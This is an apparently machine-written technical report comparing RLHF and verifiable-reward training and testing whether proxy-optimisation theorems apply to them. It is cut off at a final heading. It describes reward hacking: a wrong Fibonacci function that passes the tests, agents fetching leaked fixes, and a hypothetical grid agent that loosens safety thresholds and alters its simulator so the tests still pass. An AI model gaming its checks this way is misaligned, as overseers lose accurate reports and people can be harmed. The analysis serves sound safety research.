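# Verifiable-reward reinforcement learning and the assumptions of proxy-optimisation theorems

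## Two ways of rewarding a language model, and the claim to be tested

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring its behaviour and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers of large language models apply it after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. The score has two main sources. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), it comes from a second model that imitates human preferences. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), it comes from an automatic check of the outcome, such as a suite of tests for a program. Both scores are imperfect proxies for what the developers want. Several theorems give conditions under which an agent that raises a proxy score far enough will do badly on the real goal. Those conditions have often seemed to fit RLHF poorly, because it uses short runs and keeps the model close to its starting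 point. RLVR uses longer runs and often constrains the model less, which raises the question of whether the theorems fit it better.

Given a prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every possible response. The model viewed as this probability distribution is called the *policy*. During reinforcement learning, the training program samples responses, called *rollouts*, from the policy. A rollout might be a worked answer to a maths problem or, for a coding agent, a long sequence of commands, file edits and test runs. Each rollout receives a numerical *reward*, and the training algorithm changes the model's parameters to make rollouts with high rewards more probable. The model is given no example responses to imitate at this stage, so training can strengthen a behaviour only after it appears in some rollout.

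Training on the reward alone can carry the policy far from where it began, towards text that scores well and is no use to anyone. Many recipes therefore keep a frozen copy of the starting model, the *reference model*, and subtract a *KL penalty* from the reward. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. To estimate it, the training program divides each rollout's probability under the policy by its probability under the reference model, takes the logarithm, and averages over rollouts. The divergence is zero when the two models agree and grows as they part. A coefficient β sets the price of moving away, so that training maximises

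average reward − β × KL divergence.

In *Lecture 10* of a course on post-training, Lambert derives the best policy under this objective. To obtain it, multiply the reference model's probability for each response by exp(reward/β), then rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. With a reward of 0 or 1, the probability of a passing response relative to a failing one rises by a factor of about 2.7 when β = 1 and about 22,000 when β = 0.1.

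### RLHF, step by step

The training of InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that follows instructions, is a standard example. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe it in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They first hired about 40 contractors to write demonstrations of good responses, then trained GPT-3 to imitate those demonstrations. The resulting model served as the reference model.

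For each prompt, a contractor then ranked between four and nine responses from best to worst. A ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. The team used these pairs to train a *reward model*, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. Its training loss for a pair is −log σ(score of the preferred response − score of the other), where σ is the logistic function. The gap between two scores therefore represents the log odds that a labeller prefers the higher-scoring response, so a gap of 1 corresponds to a 73% chance.

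Reinforcement learning started only after this. The policy answered a customer's prompt, the reward model scored the answer, and the training program subtracted a KL penalty from the reward at every token (a word or piece of a word). PPO, an algorithm that limits how far any one update can move the policy, adjusted the policy's parameters.

Ouyang and colleagues included the penalty to stop the policy from over-optimising the reward model, which was an imperfect guide to what users wanted. The labellers, who stood in for the users, agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Reward models trained on some labellers' preferences correctly predicted the other labellers' preferences about 70% of the time.

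### RLVR, step by step

*Tulu 3* (2024), a report on a family of open models, introduced the name RLVR. Its method keeps the RLHF objective, including the KL penalty, but replaces the reward model with a function that returns 10 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. Most later work uses 1 and 0. The function or program that checks whether the answer is correct is called the *verifier*.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a large-scale use of the procedure. At each step in training the model DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the company drew 16 rollouts for each of 32 questions. On maths problems, the model had to put its final answer in a fixed format, such as a box, so that a simple rule could compare it with the known answer. On competition programming problems, the verifier ran the model's code against a set of test cases. A second reward covered the layout of the response,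 but nothing in the score depended on the quality of the reasoning. The algorithm then updated the policy, and the cycle began again.

That algorithm was GRPO, short for group relative policy optimisation. PPO needs an extra model to estimate how much reward to expect on a given prompt, and GRPO replaces the estimate with the average of the group. DeepSeek researchers introduced it in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), where they paired it with a learned reward model, so the choice of algorithm is not what separates RLVR from RLHF. Each rollout receives an *advantage*:

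advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Suppose the policy writes eight programs for one prompt and two of them pass. The rewards are two 1s and six 0s. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(2 × 6)/8, or about 0.433. Each passing program gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each failing one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. The update raises the probability of the two and lowers that of the six. (The exact values depend on a convention, as *OR Else* (2026) points out: dividing by seven instead of eight inside the standard deviation gives +1.62 and −0.54.)

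If all eight programs pass, or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, give the probability of such a group as pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ, where p is the policy's success rate on the prompt and G is the number of rollouts. With a success rate of one quarter and eight rollouts, this is about 10%. They also prove that the size of the update is proportional to the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so the update is largest when half the programs pass.

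### A wrong program that passes

Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates RLVR with a small coding task: write a function fib(n) that returns the nth Fibonacci number. The sequence starts 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, and each term is the sum of the two before it. Three tests decide the reward. They require fib(0) to be 0, fib(1) to be 1 and fib(10) to be 55. A program that passes all three earns 1. Now take this one:

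```python
def fib(n):
    return n * (n + 1) // 2
```

It adds up the whole numbers from 1 to n instead of computing the nth Fibonacci number. It still returns the correct values, 0, 1 and 55, on the three tested inputs, 0, 1 and 10, because 55 is both the tenth Fibonacci number and the sum of the numbers from 1 to 10. Those are the only inputs on which it is right. On the untested input 2, for example, it returns 3, but the right answer is 1.

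Three tests per task is an ordinary number. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) reports that MBPP, a widely used collection of short Python tasks, has an average of 3.1 tests per task. An extended version has 105.4, and some programs that pass the original tests fail the extended ones.

The *proxy reward* is the score that training maximises, here a pass on three tests. The *true objective* is what the designers want, a function that is correct on every input. The program above is an *accepted error*, a wrong response that the verifier accepts. If it and the correct program are the two that pass in the group of eight, both receive an advantage of +1.73. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, call the fraction of accepted responses that are wrong the *hacked share*, which in this group would be one half. They point out that the RLVR objective depends only on the total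 probability of acceptance, not on how much of it comes from correct responses.

*Reward hacking* occurs when the proxy reward rises during training while performance on the true objective falls. Say that at the start 20% of a policy's programs are correct and another 5% are accepted errors, for an average reward of 0.25. If training changes these figures to 15% and 60%, the policy is reward hacking, because the reward has tripled to 0.75 while correctness has dropped. If training changes them to 40% and 35% instead, the reward is again 0.75, and accepted errors now account for 47% of it, up from 20%. This is not reward hacking, because the policy writes twice as many correct programs as before. The reward curve alone cannot distinguish the two cases. Usage varies, and *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the Qwen Team at Alibaba, applies the term to single rollouts in which a coding agent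 exploits leaked information, for example by fetching the known fix from the internet.

The same terms apply to RLHF. The proxy reward is the reward model's score, and the true objective is a response that helps the user. One familiar failure is a long, confident answer that scores well but helps no more than a short one.

### The claim and the case against it

The argument that the theorems suit RLVR is short:

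1. The theorems assume a strong optimiser and an imperfect proxy.
2. RLVR optimises harder than RLHF does.
3. The verifiers in RLVR are imperfect.
4. So the theorems describe RLVR better than they describe RLHF.

Both premises about RLVR have support. Its runs are longer, and Lambert reports that several recent recipes, including those for the Chinese models GLM-5 and Kimi K3, have no KL penalty. The Fibonacci tests are a toy example of a verifier, but *The Verification Horizon* argues more generally that whatever developers can compute only approximates what they intend, and that optimisation widens the gap.

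DeepSeek's engineers, who have trained with both kinds of reward, came to nearly the opposite view. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) recommends rule-based checks wherever possible because they are "resistant to manipulation or exploitation". For the reasoning tasks in *DeepSeek-R1*, the company did not use learned reward models because it had seen policies hack them in large runs. It used preference rewards later in the pipeline, for general helpfulness, but only in the last 400 of that stage's 1,700 steps, because more steps risked reward hacking. Lambert goes further and calls over-optimisation unavoidable in RLHF, because the reward is itself a learned model.

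This confidence rests on two separate ideas. One is that checking the outcome gives a better proxy. If the question is the sum of the primes below 20, a response that ends in 77 has the right answer, whatever a labeller might think of its tone. The other is that a pass/fail score leaves less to exploit, because a program that already passes every test cannot score higher. A reward model, by contrast, scores any text, including text unlike anything in its training data, so a policy can keep finding odder text with higher scores. Lambert mentions policies that repeat rare tokens because a quirk of the reward model scores such text higher.

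*2025 LLM Year in Review* (2026) calls RLVR rewards "non-gameable" and gives this as the reason that developers can optimise against them for so much longer. Premise 2 is therefore true partly because many developers doubt that premise 3 matters much. If they are right, the extra training does little harm, but if they are somewhat wrong, it puts more optimisation pressure on the verifier's errors.

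The early evidence is mixed. *Tulu 3* reports over-optimisation under verifiable rewards. At lower β, the policy drifted further from its starting point and its average score over a broad set of benchmarks usually fell. This shows damage to abilities the reward did not measure, not that the policy had learned to fool the verifier. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) finds the literature divided on errors that the verifier accepts. In some studies the trained model inherited these errors from the base model, and in others reinforcement learning amplifies them.

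The step from the premises to the conclusion is also questionable. A theorem's conclusion follows only where all of its assumptions hold, and "a strong optimiser and an imperfect proxy" is a loose summary of much more specific assumptions. RLVR could fit a theorem's assumptions about the optimiser better than RLHF does but fit its assumptions about the proxy worse. Assumptions about the optimiser, the proxy and the world therefore need to be judged separately.

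Assumptions about the world are the easiest to overlook. The correct Fibonacci function also passes the three tests, so a policy can reach the maximum proxy reward without giving up any correctness. Whether it does so depends partly on how likely each program is to appear among the rollouts. A theorem that derives harm from optimisation needs a further assumption, such as a scarce resource, where using more of it to raise the proxy leaves less for the neglected goals. Whether such an assumption holds for a coding task depends on the task.

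## The theorem on incomplete proxies, assumption by assumption

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, build a scarce resource of this kind into a general model. A designer values several things but has a machine optimise an objective that includes only some of them. The paper gives conditions under which the designer ends up arbitrarily badly off, whatever path the optimisation takes. It states its assumptions explicitly, so each one can be compared with what happens in training.

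### The model

A state of the world is a list of L numbers, one for each attribute the designer values. *True utility* U measures how good a state is. It is continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute, so more of any attribute is always better.

A state s is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C is continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute. C represents the use of time, money or attention. Once C reaches zero, no attribute can increase unless another decreases. Each attribute i also has a lower bound bᵢ, the worst value it can take.

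The designer cannot write down all L attributes, so the *proxy utility* depends on only J of them, where J < L. The rest are *unmentioned attributes*. In this report's terms, the proxy utility is the proxy reward and the true utility is the true objective.

The machine, which the paper calls a robot, starts from some initial state and moves continuously through feasible states. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell require *complete optimisation*, meaning that over time proxy utility must approach its highest value among feasible states, or grow without limit if there is no highest value. They don't otherwise restrict the path.

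The paper illustrates the theorem with a recommender system that has four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four, and the squares of the attributes can add up to at most 100. The designers include only revenue and engagement in the proxy. As the system optimises the proxy, true utility rises, levels off and then drops below its starting value. The same happens when the proxy contains any other pair of attributes.

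The damage in this illustration is limited, however. The best feasible state gives each attribute a value of 5, for a total of 20. If the proxy is the sum of revenue and engagement, maximising it gives those two about 7.1 each and the others 0, for a total of 14.1. The sum-of-squares constraint also stops attributes from falling very far below zero, because a large negative number has a large square, so unlimited damage would require a constraint of a different shape.

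### An example with two attributes

Suppose true utility is s₁ + s₂, the constraint is exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) ≤ 2, and the proxy is s₁ alone. For example, a programmer might have two hours to divide between making tests pass (s₁) and making the code readable (s₂), where the quality of each is the logarithm of the hours spent on it. The only measurement comes from the tests, which measure s₁.

| s₁ (the proxy) | s₂ | True utility | Hours on tests | Hours on readability |
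|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | −1 | 0.37 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | −1.05 | −0.55 | 1.65 | 0.35 |
| 0.69 | −5.07 | −4.38 | 1.994 | 0.006 |

At the start, (−1, 0), some of the two hours is unused, so the robot can raise s₁ without changing s₂. True utility rises from −1 to 0 at the best possible state, (0, 0). After that, every extra minute on the tests is taken from readability. True utility falls slowly at first and is only down to −0.05 at s₁ = 0.2. By s₁ = 0.69, only 23 seconds are left for readability, and each further small gain in s₁ lowers s₂ by about 317 times as much.

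The proxy can never exceed ln 2, or about 0.693, its value when both hours go on the tests, so it can gain less than 0.2 after s₁ = 0.5. But true utility can keep falling until s₂ reaches its lower bound. If that bound is −100, true utility ends at about −99.3. If it is −1, the robot has to stop at a true utility of −0.51, which is worse than the peak but better than the start. If the bound is below about −1.59, the designer would have done better to leave the robot switched off.

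### The two theorems

Both theorems concern proxies that are continuous and strictly increasing in each attribute they include.

*Theorem 1.* If the robot's path converges to a final state, every unmentioned attribute is at its lower bound in that state.

The proof takes two sentences. If an unmentioned attribute were above its lower bound, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resource to raise an attribute in the proxy. That would increase the proxy, so the optimisation was not complete. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say that this result is unsurprising and may not even be bad for the designer, as the lower bound of −1 in the example confirms.

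Theorem 2 needs a definition. Optimisation is *u-costly* if, on every path along which the proxy converges to its highest value, true utility ends up at u or below. (On a path where the proxy only keeps coming back towards its highest value, true utility must keep coming back to u or below.)

*Theorem 2.* The following two statements are equivalent:

- For every number u, the set of states with C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u is compact.
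- For every number u, every such proxy on J < L attributes and every unmentioned attribute k, there is a number B such that optimisation is u-costly whenever the lower bound of k is below B.

A set of this kind is *compact* if it is closed (it contains its boundary) and bounded (it does not stretch to infinity in any direction). The condition, as Neth puts it in *Against Proxy Optimization*, is that moving far enough in any direction either breaks the resource constraint or takes the state's utility below u. This test does not use the lower bounds.

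The two-attribute example satisfies this condition. Each attribute is at most ln 2, so when their sum is at least u, each must be at least u − ln 2, which makes the set of such points bounded.

### Why the forward direction holds

The forward direction runs from compactness to damage. Fix a level u, a proxy and an unmentioned attribute k.

1. Consider the states that meet the resource constraint and the other attributes' lower bounds, and that have a true utility of at least u. If there are none, every feasible state is already worse than u and the proof is over. Otherwise the set is compact, and a continuous function on a compact set reaches a maximum. Call the state with the highest proxy utility p.
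2. Starting from p, lower attribute k slightly. The proxy does not depend on k, so it stays the same, but C falls and frees some of the resource.
3. Use the freed resource to raise one of the proxy's attributes slightly. The proxy goes up. The new state is feasible as long as k had room to fall, which is why the theorem needs a low enough bound.
4. The new state beats p on the proxy, and p had the highest proxy utility of any state worth at least u. So every state that scores above p is worth less than u. Complete optimisation eventually takes the proxy above p's score for good, and true utility then stays below u.

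The example starts at utility u = −1, for which p is roughly (0.585, −1.585). Any robot that raises s₁ above 0.585 leaves the designer worse off than at the start, and it can do so if s₂ can fall below −1.585.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove the reverse direction by construction. Where the set is not compact for some u, they build a proxy and a path on which the proxy approaches its highest value while true utility keeps returning to u or above. Neth gives a simple example in which the constraint is x + y ≤ 5, true utility is x + 2y, and the proxy is y. The robot can trade one unit of x for one unit of y forever, and each trade raises the designer's utility by one. But not every proxy is safe when the set is not compact. If the proxy in this example were x, the robot would trade y for x, and each trade would lower the designer's utility by one.

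What separates the two worlds is whether a trade gets worse with repetition. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the *sensitivity* of an attribute as the utility gained from a small increase in it, divided by the resource that the increase uses. They prove that compactness holds if every attribute's sensitivity never increases and shrinks to zero as the attribute grows, provided that U and C are sums of separate terms for each attribute and that the slopes of C stay above some positive number. In Neth's world the sensitivities are fixed at 1 and 2. In the two-attribute example they are exp(−s₁) and exp(−s₂), which do shrink to zero. (That example breaks the condition on slopes, because exp(s) flattens out as s falls. Its compactness comes from the direct argument above.)

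### Two problems with the compactness condition

Neth thinks the condition too weak in one respect and too strong in another.

It is too weak because it does not imply harm by itself. Theorem 2 guarantees damage only if some unmentioned attribute can fall far enough, which may not be possible in a given world. If s₂ has a lower bound of −1, the two-attribute example is still compact, but a robot that starts at (−1, 0) makes things better overall.

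The compactness assumption is too strong because it excludes any true utility that is bounded below. If utility never drops below some number, then the set of allowed states with at least that utility contains every state the resource constraint allows. Those states extend to minus infinity, so the set isn't compact. For example, passing s₁ + s₂ through a logistic function keeps utility between 0 and 1 and preserves the ranking of states, but breaks compactness. The robot still ends in the same state, and the designer still prefers (0, 0). Whether the outcome is "arbitrarily bad" therefore depends on the scale used for utility as well as on what the robot does.

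Neth's replacement, *Actual Balance*, assumes that some unmentioned attribute starts above its lower bound, and that every feasible state in which that attribute is at its lower bound is worse than the starting state. Together with Theorem 1, this implies that a robot whose path converges leaves the designer worse off, even if utility is bounded below. In the example with a bound of −1, Actual Balance holds if the robot starts at (0, 0) but fails if it starts at (−1, 0).

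The version that assumes Actual Balance suits language models better than Theorem 2. If the true objective is a correct program, scored 1 or 0, utility has a lower bound, so Theorem 2 does not apply as stated. Actual Balance requires only that the neglected attribute was at a reasonably good level before training and matters enough that no gain in other attributes makes up for losing it.

### From states of the world to training runs

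The model describes where a path through states of the world ends up as time goes to infinity. It contains no neural network, data or learning algorithm. It gives no rate, and Neth notes that deriving one would require stronger assumptions about the path. The theorem would still hold if a robot stayed near (0, 0) for a thousand years before finishing the job.

The machine-learning conference NeurIPS accepted *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) and published the referees' comments. One referee considered the setting too restricted to apply directly to any real reinforcement-learning problem, and thought the result depended heavily on the "strictly increasing" assumptions. Another asked how the robot related to standard models of reinforcement learning. A third objected that the model assumes an agent able to do almost anything, and that no such system existed. The third objection is somewhat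 weaker now that language models work as agents on long and varied tasks, but the first two referees' points still stand.

To apply the theorem to training, we must decide what counts as the state. It could be the policy's behaviour (how often its programs are correct, how readable they are and how fast they run), with time measured in training steps. It could instead be the world in which the finished model acts, but then the theorem applies only if the model keeps pursuing the proxy after training ends. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, point out that developers often freeze a model's parameters before deployment. A frozen model is not explicitly optimising any objective, although some researchers worry that it may behave as if it were. The comparison below therefore concerns the policy during training, except where it mentions deployment.

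### Assumptions about the optimiser

Complete optimisation means reaching or approaching the highest proxy utility in the whole feasible set, including states the robot has never visited. The proof doesn't need complete optimisation to show any particular amount of damage. In the example, the robot leaves the designer worse off than at the start once s₁ passes 0.585, which is 84% of its maximum. If the robot stopped at 0.2, almost all of its effect would be beneficial.

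Marklund and colleagues prove a general result they call Goldilocks' Law. Under a mild condition, optimising even a proxy that carries very little information about the true reward can produce a better policy than one chosen with no information about it, if a KL penalty of the right strength limits the optimisation. They name keeping the policy near a base model and stopping training early as practical ways to limit it.

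RLHF usually does both, and with a KL penalty even a perfect optimiser would stop short of the highest reward. The question is whether a typical run still optimises far enough that raising the reward model's score further does harm.

For RLVR, complete optimisation would mean that every rollout on every training prompt passes. How well this assumption fits real runs depends on whether they get near that point and whether they find the errors that the verifier accepts but the reference model almost never writes. If such responses never appear among the rollouts, even a long run without any penalty could settle well below the maximum in the theorem.

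### Assumptions about the proxy

*The proxy is strictly increasing.* Step 3 of the proof depends on this, because there must always be some way to turn a freed resource into a higher score. The question for RLHF is whether some other text nearly always scores higher, and whether a policy can find it. In RLVR, the assumption fails for any program that already passes all its tests, although the policy's average pass rate can keep rising while other programs fail. (A later section puts a cap on the proxy in the two-attribute example to see how much damage survives.)

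*The proxy leaves something out.* In the theorem's model, the proxy does not depend on the unmentioned attributes. A reward model reads the whole response, so in principle any visible feature of the text could affect its score, but it is likely to miss whatever the labellers could not judge, such as whether a long program works. Test suites have more obvious gaps. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a verifier that checks the visible tests but ignores how much computing power or memory the program uses. Evidence is needed in each case to show which omissions matter and how large they are.

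Making the proxy complete would not remove the problem. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study *tradeoff proxies*, which include every attribute and rise with each one, but weigh them wrongly. If the set of feasible states is bounded and contains an efficient state (one in which no attribute can rise unless another falls) with true utility of η or less, then there is a tradeoff proxy whose optimisation brings true utility down to η or below. Their example is a restaurant run by an agent that values both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. With the wrong weights, the agent's best plan is to serve as many meals as possible and give up on satisfaction altogether.

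The same thing happens in the two-attribute example. A proxy of 0.99s₁ + 0.01s₂ includes readability, but the state that maximises it has a true utility of about −3.2. The small weight does limit the loss, because true utility now stops falling at that value however low the bound on s₂ is. A team that adds a weak readability grader to a test suite has a proxy much like this one. Cross and colleagues stress that they prove only that such proxies exist, not that training is likely to produce one.

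*The proxy stays fixed.* Theorem 2 concerns a single proxy that the designer never revises. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove more hopeful results for designers who update the proxy, which are covered in the later discussion of changing rewards. How well this assumption fits RLHF depends on how often a team collects new comparisons and retrains its reward model. For RLVR, it depends on whether engineers notice an exploit and repair the verifier before the policy has learned to rely on it.

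### Assumptions about the world

The theorem assumes that *the attributes compete*. In the model this follows from the constraint, since C rises with every attribute. The Fibonacci task breaks the assumption. If "correct on input n" is a separate attribute for each n, the three tests cover only three attributes, so the proxy is incomplete in the sense the theorem requires. But the attributes do not compete, because the correct function maximises all of them at once.

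Competition is more plausible for things that take effort. In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) model an agent that divides a limited effort budget among several dimensions of quality, only some of which are evaluated. The agent's behaviour depends partly on the evaluation and partly on the true objective. They prove that the agent never puts more effort into an unevaluated dimension than the designer's ideal allocation would, and that total quality falls short of the ideal.

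The shortfall can be small. In a simple example, two dimensions are equally valuable but only one is evaluated. Quality in each is the square root of the effort spent on it, and total effort is 1. An agent that gives equal weight to the evaluation and the true objective spends 80% of its effort on the evaluated dimension. Total quality is then 1.34, compared with 1.41 for an even split. If the agent follows the evaluation alone, total quality drops to 1. Competition between dimensions therefore distorts how effort is spent, but does not by itself cause disaster. Wang and Huang also note that the effect weakens where dimensions rise together, as when careful reasoning makes an answer both more accurate and more coherent.

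So in both kinds of training, it is an empirical question whether the unmentioned attributes fall, stay the same or rise as the proxy reward rises. In RLHF, response length and the reader's patience are limited, so reassurance may displace substance. In RLVR, an agent with a limited number of tokens may use fewer of them by writing code tailored to the tests than by solving the problem. On other tasks, the correct solution may be the way to pass that uses the fewest tokens, in which case earning the reward does not compete with solving the problem.

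*An unmentioned attribute can fall far enough.* Theorem 2 requires that the attribute's minimum value be low, and Actual Balance requires at least a minimum that the designer would mind reaching. An RLHF model that answers questions can produce useless or harmful text, and how bad that is depends on who acts on it. When an RLVR model gets a maths problem wrong in a sealed training environment, the harm is limited to that wrong answer.

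An agent that runs real systems can do more damage. Marklund and colleagues imagine one that maintains the software for an electricity grid and earns reward for keeping outages low and passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. It scores very well on both measures until there is a catastrophic blackout.

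Their theorem bounds true reward between −1 and 1, so it does not rely on unlimited losses. It defines a catastrophe as an expected reward below a safety threshold, which is no higher than what a policy chosen in complete ignorance would earn. An agent that fully maximises a fixed proxy can stay above the threshold only if the proxy carries at least D/p bits of information about the true reward. Here p is the chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about the most attainable outcome. D is a KL divergence that grows as the results of optimising an arbitrary reward get worse relative to the threshold.

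With a threshold of 0.5, a value of 0.01 for optimising an arbitrary reward, and p equal to one in a million, the bound is about 2.3 million bits, or less than 300 kilobytes, which is hardly prohibitive. Marklund and colleagues believe that safe outcomes are far harder to specify in open-ended environments, where a single outcome might take terabytes to describe. Their basic theorem also assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other, although an extension allows perfect generalisation within groups of similar outcomes. The theorem applies equally to a reward learned from human choices and to a count of unit tests passed, so it gives no reason to expect RLVR to be worse than RLHF. Any difference would have to come from how hard each method optimises and what its models can do once deployed.

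## Theorems on hackable rewards, error tails and correlated proxies

The incomplete-proxy theorem derives its damage from a scarce resource. Four other results on imperfect rewards do without one, and each assumes something different about the optimiser. A small example is enough to compare them. A model answers a single prompt, and each answer is correct, an accepted error or a rejected response. The verifier accepts every correct answer. A policy then comes down to three probabilities, as in these two cases:

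| Policy | Correct | Accepted error | Rejected | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Policy B earns more reward than policy A, but it is right only 30% of the time, against 50% for A.

### Hackable pairs of rewards

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy reward and a true reward *hackable* on a set of policies if some policy in the set has a higher proxy return but a lower true return than another. A policy's return is the total reward it earns on average. Policies A and B are such a pair, so the pass/fail reward is hackable. If no such pair exists, the two rewards are *unhackable*, and raising the proxy return can never lower the true return.

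Some pairs of rewards are unhackable for uninteresting reasons. One of the two may be *trivial*, meaning that every policy in the set gets the same reward under it, or the two may be *equivalent*, meaning that they rank all the policies in the same order. The main theorem is that no other pairs are unhackable if the set of policies contains an open set, meaning that it includes some policy and every other policy whose probabilities are close enough to that policy's.

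The example shows why. For any policy that gives all three kinds of answer some probability, shifting 0.02 of probability from correct answers and 0.01 from rejected answers to accepted errors raises the reward by 0.01 and lowers correctness by 0.02. Shifts a thousand times smaller have proportionally smaller effects, so even a tiny neighbourhood contains two policies where the one with the higher reward is less often correct. The general proof relies on the same linearity, but replaces the three probabilities with *visit counts*, which record how often a policy takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less.

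Skalse and colleagues show that the theorem still applies when the policy set is restricted to policies within any fixed margin of the maximum proxy return, or to policies that are almost deterministic. In the example, a policy with probabilities of 0.97, 0.01 and 0.02 has a proxy return of 0.98. A policy with probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 has a higher proxy return, 0.99, although its correctness is seven percentage points lower.

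With a finite set of policies, however, a pass/fail reward can be unhackable without being trivial or equivalent to correctness. Suppose the model must always give the same kind of answer. It then has three possible policies, with rewards of 1, 1 and 0 and correctness of 1, 0 and 0. Wherever the two measures rank a pair of policies differently, one of them scores both policies equally, so raising the reward never lowers correctness.

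Skalse and colleagues proved that for any finite set of policies and any reward function, there is a second, non-trivial reward function that is unhackable with respect to the first but not equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) makes a small correction to this statement by requiring that the policies' visit counts do not all lie on one line. This condition excludes, for example, a set of just two policies. If the first reward function ranks one policy above the other, a second can only agree (equivalent), disagree (hackable) or tie them (trivial).

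The corrected theorem guarantees that some safe proxy exists, but not that any particular verifier is safe. Adding a second prompt to the example makes the pass/fail reward hackable even among deterministic policies. A model that always answers the first prompt correctly and always fails the second has an average reward of 0.5 and is right half the time. Switching to a model that always gives wrong answers the verifier accepts on both prompts raises the average reward to 1 but lowers accuracy to zero.

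Whether an omission matters can also depend on its size. In an example from the 2022 paper, a robot either cleans or ignores each of three equally valuable rooms. A proxy that counts two of the rooms is unhackable, but one that counts only the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth more.

Real language models do not strictly satisfy the open-set condition. Possible texts vastly outnumber the parameters in any network, so the policies that a network can represent form a thin surface in the space of all policies. For a verifier, though, it is enough that changes to the parameters can move the total probability of correct answers and the total probability of accepted errors independently. A pair like A and B then exists. The equivalent condition for a reward model is about as easy to meet, so this theorem fits RLHF and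 RLVR equally well.

The theorem also doesn't show whether training ever finds the pair. Skalse and colleagues assume nothing about the path an optimiser takes, and stress that "*hackability* is far from a guarantee of hacking". Their definition includes pairs that are of no practical concern. For example, if a dishwashing robot could solve climate change while leaving the dishes dirty, its reward would be hackable, but the robot is very unlikely to come across that behaviour while learning to wash dishes. A later section covers a condition, given by Moya and colleagues, under which training against a faulty verifier does pass through such a pair.

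### The path of steepest ascent

Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) use it to describe a pattern over the course of optimisation, in which the true return first rises and then falls as the optimiser increases the proxy.

They represent a list of visit counts as a point in space. The points for all possible policies fill a *polytope*, a flat-sided shape whose corners correspond to deterministic policies, and each reward function is a direction in that space. In the example, the polytope is a triangle with corners at "always correct", "always an accepted error" and "always rejected".

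*Steepest ascent* moves the point in whichever available direction raises the proxy fastest. In the interior of the polytope, this also raises the true return as long as the angle between the two reward directions is less than 90°. Eventually the path hits a side and has to turn to follow it, and the new direction may lower the true return. Each turn takes the path further from the direction of the proxy, so the true return becomes more likely to fall as optimisation continues.

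With the pass/fail reward, the angle between proxy and correctness is 60°. From policy A, steepest ascent takes probability away from rejected answers and shares it equally between correct answers and accepted errors. It reaches the side of the triangle with probabilities of 0.7 for correct answers, 0.3 for accepted errors and 0 for rejected answers, and stops there because every point on that side earns the maximum reward of 1. Although the reward is hackable, this path raises correctness from 0.5 to 0.7.

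Suppose the verifier is replaced by a grader that gives 0.8 to a correct answer and 1 to the error, perhaps because the wrong answer reads better. The path from A reaches the side at about 0.63, 0.37 and 0, so correctness rises at first. But reward now increases along the side towards the corner where every answer is an error. The path follows the side to that corner, and correctness falls from 0.63 to zero.

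A pass/fail score avoids this second stage by giving correct answers and accepted errors the same reward. A learned reward model rarely produces exact ties, so on this point RLHF fits the theory better than RLVR. The comparison treats a whole response as one action and adjusts its probability directly, but actual training adjusts parameters that many responses and prompts share. An update that makes an accepted error more likely can therefore also make a correct answer less likely.

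Karwowski and colleagues tested how often the true return rises and then falls in small simulated worlds, including grids, trees and randomly generated environments. They varied the strength of optimisation and the distance between the proxy and the true reward, and found this pattern in 19.3% of the experiments. They calculated the policies by value iteration, a method for small problems with known rules, so the figure is not an estimate for neural networks.

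They also derive a rule for stopping early, which requires an upper bound θ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. At each step, the designer divides the gain in proxy return by the distance the point has moved. Training stops when this rate drops below sin θ times the length of the proxy's reward vector (after removing the part of the vector that has no effect on how policies compare). If training continued, the return under at least one true reward compatible with the bound would start to fall.

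In the grader example, the angle is about 71° and the rule's threshold is 0.71. The rate falls from 0.75 in the interior to 0.14 along the side, which is below the threshold, so training stops at the turn, where correctness is highest.

The rule prevented every fall in the experiments, but on average it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. It is pessimistic because it guards against every true reward within the angle. The guarantee no longer holds if the real angle is larger than θ. An RLVR team could estimate the angle by having experts check a sample of responses. The distance moved would be harder to obtain because it depends on the probability of every possible response.

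### Heavy-tailed errors and the KL penalty

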